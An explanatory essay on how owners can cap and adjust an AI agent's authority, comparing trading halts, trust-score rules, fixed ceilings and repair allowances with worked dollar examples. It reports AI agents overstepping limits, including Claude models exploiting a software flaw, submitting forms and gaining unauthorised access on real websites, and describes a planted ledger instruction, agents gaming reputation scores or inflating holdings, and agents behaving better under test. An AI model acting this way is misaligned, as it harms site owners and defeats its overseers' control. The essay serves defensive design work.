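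From the first trading day of 2016, China's stock markets paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 5%, and closed for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%. After the pause, it reached 7% in about six minutes. On 7 January, it fell 5% in the first 15 minutes of trading and reached 7% about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

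The best evidence for a rush is how quickly the market fell those last two percentage points. Anyone who wanted to sell after the pause knew that the market might close within minutes and leave them holding their shares overnight. The regulator itself said the halts had a certain magnet effect, although it didn't consider them the main cause of the fall.

Investors had other reasons to sell. A survey published on 4 January showed manufacturing shrinking, the central bank set a weaker exchange rate on 7 January, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Orders also pile up during a pause, so prices might have dropped quickly once trading resumed even if nobody had feared another halt.

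The index's later falls fit either reading. It closed down about 5% on 11 January and about 6% on 26 January, so it could fall steeply without any halts. But it didn't close down 7% on either day, whereas on both days when the halts applied and the index fell 5%, it went on to fall 7%. Four days in one month are too few to settle the question, and the regulator's new restrictions on large shareholders' sales took effect at about the same time as it dropped the halts.

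The narrow gap between the two triggers probably mattered. In the United States, where the gap is six percentage points instead of two, prices did not reach the second trigger after any of the four pauses in March 2020. An owner could likewise leave a wide gap between the loss that prompts a warning and the loss that stops the agent.

It isn't clear that a language-model agent would rush in the same way. To do so, it would need to know the rule and how close it was to the threshold, and care about what it could no longer do after crossing it. Hiding the threshold would remove the reason to rush but also make planning harder. The bracket order is less likely to end badly if the agent can see that its limit is about to fall.

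### A rule that cuts quickly and restores slowly

Many owners would want a limit that falls at the first sign of trouble and comes back only after a period of good behaviour. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule of this kind, which they call TRAP. It gives an agent one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, based on a score:

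g = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each of the three inputs is between 0 and 1. The boundaries between levels are at scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, so a score of 0.52 supports level 3. At each interval, the rule goes through these steps in order:

- If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, cut the agent's level immediately to the one its score supports, unless it is already lower.
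- Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level, count one good interval. After three in a row, raise the agent by one level and start counting again.
- Otherwise, leave the level alone and reset the count to zero.

Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that needs three intervals in a row to move in either direction. They ran both on the same 100 simulated histories, each 100 intervals long. The agent's condition worsened sharply at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. TRAP cut the agent's authority in the interval when the trouble began, and the symmetric rule did so two intervals later. TRAP first raised the agent's authority an average of 10.7 intervals after the recovery began, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule.

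TRAP is designed to restore authority cautiously, yet on average it gives the first increase sooner than the symmetric rule. This may be because it cuts authority further. Suppose the score falls to 0.18. TRAP puts the agent at level 0 and lets it rise once its score has stayed at 0.25 or above for three intervals. The symmetric rule has a margin in both directions, so it leaves the agent at level 1 unless the score drops below 0.15. To rise from level 1, the agent needs a score of 0.40. The TRAP agent gets its first increase much sooner, but that only brings it to the level the other agent already has. The two rules gave the first increase at the same time in 65 of the 99 histories where both gave one, so TRAP's average advantage comes from the other 34. The 10.7 intervals are the time to a first increase, not to a full recovery.

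TRAP's early increases also came with weaker evidence of trust. On average, 55.5% of its increases after the recovery began happened while the trust input was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule. The 0.60 cutoff was arbitrary, but the difference is expected from a rule that acts earlier while trust is still rising.

In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues spread the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. Recovery began 20 intervals after the deterioration started, and they counted how many of those 20 intervals the agent spent with more authority than its score supported.

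| Intervals over which the score declines | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Level never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP went from being by far the best rule to being no better than having no rule, because it compares each score only with the previous one and a decline in small steps never triggers it. If the score falls from 0.52 to 0.22 in ten steps of 0.03, the agent stays at level 3 although its score now supports only level 1. The US trading halts have the same weakness, since they measure each day's fall from the previous close. The symmetric rule responds to a slow decline because it compares the score with the boundary of the current level, but it still leaves the agent with too much authority about half the time.

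Shihab and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, adding a fallback that responds to both how low the score is and how fast it is falling. It would probably catch the slow declines, but with some delay or more false alarms, depending on how many low scores it required before triggering.

An agent's level depends on its past as well as its present condition. In an earlier analysis of the same rule, agents with the same score, about 0.54, could be anywhere from level 0 to level 3. An owner therefore can't tell from an agent's level whether it reflects the agent's condition today or a drop that the rule didn't account for.

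These results come from artificial data. No real agent ran under TRAP, and the levels carry no actual permissions, so the simulation can't measure how much harm the excess authority would have allowed. It also assumes the score is reliable, but a deceived agent may look stable and trustworthy until the money is gone. The weakness with slow declines is better supported than the benefits, because it follows from the rule itself and would occur with any data in which no single drop exceeds 0.10.

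### A cut that people decided on

In October 2026 Anthropic tightened its agents' limits far more bluntly, by cutting web access in every internal evaluation. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company did this after it found Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic says that, besides using link shorteners, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and accessed data protected by an access token or a fee. Rijo also mentions a made-up tip to the police. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

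Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers this behaviour much less severe than the incidents it disclosed earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in another company's test environment connected them to the internet. It also describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which a model that was deliberately given internet access took unauthorised actions online. Fortune reported that Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems by the start of September.

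Under a rule like TRAP, which compares each observation with the one before, the October cases would have counted as an improvement over the summer's. People could conclude from the whole series that the limit was still too loose. They could also cut access for all evaluations, including those that had caused no trouble, reasonably assuming that the same models might do the same thing elsewhere.

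However, the decision took time, and some of the actions on real websites had already happened when Anthropic suspended access. Only something like the automatic blocker could have stopped them as they occurred. Suspending access also makes the tests less informative, because they can't show how an agent behaves on the live internet. But Anthropic could cut off all its tests from the web at once without leaving customers with half-finished orders. The manufacturer would find it harder to cut off an agent that keeps a production line supplied.

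Restoring access is a separate decision. According to the headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Taken literally, that condition is very demanding, because no number of clean tests can guarantee that an agent will never misbehave. A looser condition would let someone in a hurry decide that things looked safe enough. The manufacturer would face the same pressure to hurry on the first morning without deliveries, so it should decide beforehand who may restore the agent's limit and what they need to check first.

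## Designs that combine a fixed ceiling with live adjustment

Several proposals from 2026 let software lower an AI agent's authority automatically. They differ mainly in who or what may raise it again.

### A ceiling for each task

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design from Cloudflare in which nothing can widen an agent's authority during a task. The owner writes a template for each kind of task, listing what the agent may read, change and send. When a task starts, the system keeps only what the template and the permissions of the person behind the task both allow, applies the data owner's rules, and fixes the result as the task's ceiling. After that, certain events remove permissions, and only a newly authorised task can have them again. Silverlock calls this one-way reduction the Trust Ratchet.

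In Silverlock's example, a finance team's agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. For ten minutes, it may fetch the report, read the ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary in a fixed format to one channel. The report is confidential, so the system closes the agent's connections to the processor and the support desk before showing it the report. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do this but fails because the system has already withdrawn its access to the support desk, which the original ceiling allowed.

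Silverlock acknowledges that a broad rule of this kind will also block harmless work, but says those blocks show the owner how to improve the template for later tasks. That is a good answer when the blocked task is a summary that can wait a day, but it helps less when a manufacturer's agent can't order Friday's parts. Silverlock reports no test, so it isn't clear how often such blocks would happen.

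Requests for wider authority go to a policy owner. The system can suggest adding a permission when repeated blocks coincide with failed work. Repetition alone is weak evidence that the permission is needed, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine.

A ceiling for each task doesn't limit the total across tasks. If a schedule starts the job every night, the agent gets the full template again each time without anyone deciding that it should. An agent that lost $500 in each task would start the next with the same authority, so an owner who wants to limit total losses also needs a limit that carries over between tasks.

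### Permissions that depend on reputation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lets authority grow with an agent's record. Permissions last only while the agent meets the required trust measures. Agents with low trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation work with little intervention. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, the system cancels its access and any access it has passed on to other agents. For high-stakes systems, the agent gets access only for the immediate task, and where appropriate a person must approve it first.

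Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can game such a system by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. They suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials, each for a specific skill. The manufacturer's agent might then have a credential for buying standard bearings, which wouldn't count towards buying metal on a volatile market. These credentials separate types of work but don't account for order size, and 300 clean orders of $500 are still weak evidence about an order of $5,000.

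Rivals can also sabotage a reputation by reporting failures that never happened. Tomašev and colleagues would let panels of experts or AI agents settle disputes, with both sides putting up money. That may be worth doing for a large contract, but it would be slow and expensive for a $40 sale. They propose the framework without testing it. The basic mechanism also has no ceiling, so a high reputation could lead to a very high limit.

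### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, accept that an agent may earn authority, but only under "a bound that no performance can move". The owner fixes a ceiling B, which is a set of permitted effects. At time t, the system proposes some authority for the agent, and an outside monitor cuts it down to

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

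The system may reduce the agent's authority freely, but it can expand that authority only with evidence of a kind the owner specified in advance. Only a new grant from the owner can change B. The owner also lists which changes to the agent can leave the grant in force. If the developer replaces the model and that change isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant, even if every order is still under $500.

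Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent can't take its effects beyond the ceiling, B. In their proof, an action's effects lie within what the monitor verified, which lies within the active authority, which lies within B. This requires that every action pass through the monitor, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that the monitor never underestimates an action's effects. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, a monitor that records the sale of a faulty pressure valve as a $40 transaction would place the sale far below any ceiling and miss the harm the valve could cause.

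The proof also implies that a good record can't lower the guaranteed bound if the agent can produce the evidence itself, for example by passing tests that it runs. Such evidence may help the owner decide how much authority to switch on, but a hostile agent could produce it too, so the owner should plan for the possibility that the agent will use everything up to B. Lowering the bound requires something the agent can't supply, such as an independent audit or a fresh signature from a person.

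Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that B is still hard to choose, because a high ceiling guarantees little and a low one interrupts useful work. They haven't measured either effect.

### Checks that a good score can't outweigh

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) argues against adding up the evidence. The paper's Runtime Assurance Contract is a list of mandatory checks, such as whether the agent's information is current and whether a qualified reviewer is available. The agent may act only if every check that applies passes, so a single failed or unknown result blocks the action however strong the other evidence is. If no reviewer can respond in time, the agent must wait or stop.

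A weighted score can let good results on some measures offset a serious problem on another. In the TRAP formula that Shihab and colleagues simulated, an agent with the highest possible risk still scores 0.6 if its trust and stability are perfect, which is enough to reach the third of five levels above zero.

Zabolotnii compared the two approaches on 174 constructed file changes by a coding agent. Half were harmless, 63 should have been blocked and 24 needed human review. The scoring rule gave three alarms weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocked a change when the total reached 0.6, a setting from a vendor's published example.

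| Rule | Allowed, of 63 to block | Allowed, of 24 to review | Refused, of 87 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, refusing at 0.6 | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Every check must pass, first run | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Every check must pass, after repairs | 0 | 0 | 2 |

No single alarm could raise the score to the 0.6 threshold, so the score let through nearly everything that set off just one. But when Zabolotnii lowered the threshold to 0.05, the score and the checks gave the same result in every case. With yes-or-no alarms, the two rules always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one alarm is then enough to refuse.

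The choice of rule matters less than whether an alarm exists. A model from another company wrote 124 further cases without seeing the checks, and both the checks and the retuned score allowed 35 of the 79 bad changes. Some of these were fake passwords or were outside what the alarms were meant to catch. After Zabolotnii set those aside and corrected two faults in the test, 16 of 62 still got through. In a separate simulation of 72 attempts to merge code, the contract and a conventional system with the same features both matched every label from two AI judges. An owner who already has careful checks may therefore gain nothing from adopting this design.

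Zabolotnii acknowledges that blocking by default can also do harm by delaying medical care or shutting down a service, and proposes setting service limits and making someone responsible for a safe fallback. The experiments didn't measure how refusals would affect a working business.

### Evidence that no longer applies

An agent's test results can still be valid but no longer apply because conditions have changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) therefore proposes checking both whether each piece of evidence is still valid and whether it applies to present conditions. The owner's policy uses the evidence that passes both checks to set a limit, which can never exceed a ceiling the owner declared.

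Shajari tested this with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and in normal markets the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000. When the market entered a state that the agent's tests hadn't covered, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders. The agent regained its former authority when normal conditions returned. In another test, the system rejected an order that it had approved before the agent's authority was cut but had not yet sent to the broker.

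This would address a problem in the trading fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, where agents used the same median leverage in calm and volatile markets. But in the test, a script changed the market's label, so the result shows that the software follows its rules, not that it would detect a change in a real market. The result also depended heavily on the policy. Given the same facts, a more tolerant policy cut the limit only to $5,000 and allowed live trading to continue.

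An agent that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test, so even genuine, current evidence can be misleading. Shajari suggests expanding authority in stages and adding a check on whether the evidence predicts behaviour in real use, but hasn't built either.

The table compares the five designs.

| Design | What lowers authority | What can raise it | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
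| Silverlock | Listed events during a task | A policy owner, for future tasks | Ceiling for each task |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Falling reputation or an alarm | Better reputation, sometimes with human approval | Value caps for low-trust agents |
| Zhang and Zhang | Any proposal to reduce it | Evidence the owner specified | Ceiling that only a new grant changes |
| Zabolotnii | A failed or unknown check | All checks passing, with review where required | Boundary set by policy |
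| Shajari | Evidence that has expired or no longer applies | Evidence that applies again, under the owner's policy | Ceiling the owner declares |

### The smallest of three limits

An owner can combine a ceiling with live adjustment in one line:

L = min(C, k × W, m × M)

C is a fixed ceiling, W is the agent's holdings and M is an outside quantity such as the market's daily turnover. Suppose the manufacturer sets C at $1,000, k at 5% and m at 1%, and the agent buys standard bearings in a market that turns over $150,000 a day.

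| Holdings | Fixed $500 | 5% of holdings | 1% of turnover | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | $500 | $1,500 | $500 |
| $40,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | $500 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| $8,000 | $500 | $400 | $1,500 | $400 |

If the agent starts with $100,000 and pays a fake supplier the maximum ten times in a row, it loses $10,000 under the combined rule, about $40,100 under the 5% limit and $5,000 under the fixed limit. If it starts with $8,000, it loses about $3,200 under the combined rule, $5,000 under the fixed limit and, by the sixth payment, all $8,000 under the turnover limit alone.

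The turnover term sets the limit when the agent trades in a small market. If the agent switches to surplus fittings with a turnover of $30,000 a day, its limit is at most $300 however rich it becomes. Using the smallest term matters here for the same reason that Zabolotnii rejects weighted scores. If the limit were the average of the three terms, an agent with $100,000 in holdings would have a limit of $2,100, because its wealth would outweigh the danger of moving prices in a thin market.

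The ceiling should reflect the worst single mistake the owner would accept, including harm to other people. The $1,000 here is invented, and no formula can supply the right figure. Any fixed ceiling will also become outdated, as the thresholds for the 1988 trading halts did, so the owner needs to set a date to reconsider it.

The rule still covers only one action at a time. Armesto and Kolb (2026) show in *Toward a Science of Intent* why an agent also needs limits on whole sequences of actions. An organisation may let someone draft a payment or approve one, but not do both in the same workflow. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) combines a fixed ceiling for each action with a rolling cap on the total, and stops the agent if it breaches the rolling cap. The manufacturer could likewise set a rolling cap of $3,000 a week.

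Each helper would have its own $1,000 ceiling unless the owner divides a single ceiling among them. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running groups of agents in which authority and budgets can only shrink as one agent creates another. That is the right principle for the ceiling and the market share, though *L3M* used far more tokens than Claude Code at a similar number of model calls per solved task.

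### What the ceiling costs in growth

The combined rule gives up some of the growth that makes a percentage limit attractive. Suppose again that the agent wins 53% of its even-money bets and always stakes the maximum, starting with $10,000 in a market large enough that turnover doesn't matter. These are approximate typical results:

| Bets | Fixed $500 | 5% of holdings | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
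| 1,000 | $40,000 | $57,600 | $57,000 |
| 2,000 | $70,000 | $332,000 | $117,000 |

The ceiling costs almost nothing for the first thousand bets. It has no effect until the agent reaches $20,000, and for a while after that the smaller stakes reduce the swings, which helps the typical result. By 2,000 bets, the ceiling has cost the owner nearly two thirds of the fund.

That loss occurs only if the agent has an edge and its owner leaves the profits in the account. An owner who withdraws everything above $20,000 gives up nothing, because the 5% limit never exceeds the $1,000 ceiling. When an agent loses money on average, as every model in KellyBench did, a lower ceiling reduces its expected losses.

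### Fast cuts and slow increases

The formula doesn't specify when the limit should change. A cautious owner would lower it immediately and raise it only at a scheduled review. Suppose the agent's holdings reach $40,000 on day 20. Its limit stays at $500 until the day-30 review and then rises to $1,000. If its holdings fall to $8,000 on day 45, the limit drops to $400 that day and stays there until the next review, even if its holdings recover sooner.

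Waiting for a review is useful because an agent can inflate its holdings within hours, for example by borrowing or overpaying for a single fitting. A reviewer with the bank statements has a chance to catch this, while an automatic increase would let the agent use the higher limit before anyone checked.

The evidence for fast cuts comes mostly from rules and simulations. *AGENTCAP* (2026) gives each agent a trust score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8:

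- After a normal action: t + 0.01 × (1 − t)
- After an anomaly: 0.7 × t

One anomaly lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent needs 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8. After two anomalies in a row it loses permission to make changes, and after three the system isolates it. In tests of 23 settings, isolation came after one to ten anomalies, so the owner's choice of numbers largely determines how strict the rule is.

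Even a rule that quickly lowers an agent's score can allow steady failure. If an agent had one anomaly in every hundred actions, evenly spaced, its score would recover to about 0.85 before each anomaly and then fall to about 0.6. The agent would indefinitely keep its permission to make changes, even though its 1% failure rate would be too high for $5,000 purchases.

The combined rule handles a slow loss of money better than TRAP because it recalculates the limit from current holdings instead of waiting for a sudden drop. But it can cut the limit too readily. Shajari warns of attacks that make an agent look untrustworthy so that it loses authority. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has $2,000 in cash and 2,000 fittings valued at the last traded price of $4. If a rival sells a single fitting for $1, the agent's holdings appear to fall from $10,000 to $4,000 and its limit drops to $200. Shajari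 proposes asking for corroboration when a signal is ambiguous and responding at once when a serious failure is confirmed. In this example, an independent price source would provide the corroboration.

Designers have to judge how often to hold reviews and whether the limit may return automatically to the last level a reviewer approved. Making a business wait two weeks after a one-day dip in prices would be unnecessarily strict, but an automatic return also helps an agent whose holdings recovered only because someone manipulated a price.

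### Who reviews an increase

The case for an outside reviewer is stronger. JPMorgan's traders escaped a risk limit after an analyst in their own office built the model that measured their risk, and Zhang and Zhang explain why evidence from the agent can't guarantee a tighter bound.

Several designs include this separation. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a person can raise an agent's level for a particular skill, a simple program can lower it after a severe failure, and agents can't edit the records that set it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) requires an agent to meet measured conditions and then receive separate authorisation before promotion. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* calls for someone other than the agent's developers to set and review its ceiling.

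An outside reviewer can still be careless, like the Claude Code testers who approved dangerous commands. A monthly review of one limit should get more attention than each of hundreds of requests, but nobody has shown that owners review limits well. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) includes human attention among the budgets that should determine how much autonomy an agent gets. For the manufacturer, this would mean scheduling no more reviews than the owner has time to read.

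It is less certain what the reviewer should require. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a proposal to widen an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its actions without changes, but notes that no measurement supports that number. It recommends keeping a separate record for each type of action. It also counts a rising approval rate against widening the agent's authority if people also have to reverse more actions later. If the owner approves more of the agent's orders while the factory sends more of them back, the owner is probably approving out of habit.

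### Comparing with the first limit as well as the last

Comparing a proposed limit with both the current limit and the original one guards against many small increases adding up. Research on side effects supports using both baselines, since it found faults with using either alone. The arithmetic of repeated 10% increases is better evidence because it applies to any limit.

In the combined rule, the ceiling keeps the limit from exceeding $1,000, twice the original $500, but repeated increases to the ceiling could weaken that protection. If the owner raises it by 10% at each annual review, it passes $2,000 at the eighth. A review form could therefore show the proposed, current and first ceilings. When the proposed ceiling is more than double the first, the owner could require a fresh decision about the worst loss a single action might cause. Doubling is an arbitrary trigger, but it makes someone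 consider the total change before it becomes very large.

Zhang and Zhang apply a similar idea to the agent itself. Their monitor checks every change since the owner granted the agent its authority, so an agent that goes through several versions can't keep that authority if any of the changes between them lacked the owner's permission.

### Letting unused authority expire

Unused authority carries risk without current benefit, and evidence from phone apps and government accounts suggests that people rarely remove it unprompted. Experiments with expiry in TCP showed that a tighter limit needn't slow a transfer. But this evidence doesn't show how long an agent should keep a permission it isn't using. Silverlock points out that an unused permission may cover a rare recovery path, and the manufacturer might need to place a large order only once a year.

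*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes temporary permissions instead. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can lease more within bounds the owner sets. Each lease uses part of a budget that refills, which gives the agent a reason to choose actions that need less authority. When the lease ends, the agent returns to the baseline. If it keeps needing the same extra permission for legitimate work, the owner can consider adding it permanently.

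This suits permissions that an agent needs every few weeks. A single approval would be safer for the manufacturer's $5,000 spring order. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to one exact action and lets it expire, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. The owner could approve that order from that supplier for a week, without raising the $1,000 ceiling or keeping a high limit all year.

### A reserved allowance for repairs

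When a limit tightens, the agent may still need to finish a payment, return goods or reverse a bad change. The owner can set aside a separate repair allowance for these actions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) includes a guaranteed basic budget so that one failure doesn't leave an agent unable to do its work. A repair allowance is a narrower version that the agent can use only to reduce the owner's exposure or complete something the owner already approved.

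For the manufacturer, it might have three parts:

- **Payments:** up to $1,000 a month for the second half of approved orders, cancellation fees and return shipping.
- **Sales:** permission to sell existing stock to approved buyers at close to the market price.
- **Undoing changes:** up to 200 restorations, each of which can only put back a value from the log.

With this allowance, the agent could correct 200 wrong prices at once and make the second payment for the custom brackets, even after its ordinary limits had fallen. Without an exception, Shajari's rule against using old approvals might block that payment and lose the deposit.

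The system should check each repair against the order book or the change log. Even a genuine restoration can be harmful. For example, an attacker might have the agent restore an old software setting that reopens a security hole. The owner can reduce this risk by letting the agent undo only its own recent changes and making it stop after repeated failures. Podala Narasimha's design already hands the problem to a person when an agent keeps failing to repair the same thing.

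Sales need a further restriction because dumping stock can start the kind of selling spiral described earlier. An owner should exempt these sales from the 5% limit but keep the limit based on market turnover. In a market that trades $30,000 a day, the agent could sell $300 at a time, with a daily cap to prevent hundreds of such sales in an afternoon.

Under Silverlock's design, an agent can't regain lost permissions during a task, so the owner could write a repair template in advance and run it as a new task with a different agent. This keeps a deceived agent from cleaning up its own mistake, though the new agent may know less about what went wrong.

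An agent needs some repair allowance because tasks can fail halfway through, but the owner can only guess its size until there are records to work from. A sensible first estimate would be the cost of finishing or cancelling everything the agent had open on its busiest day last year.
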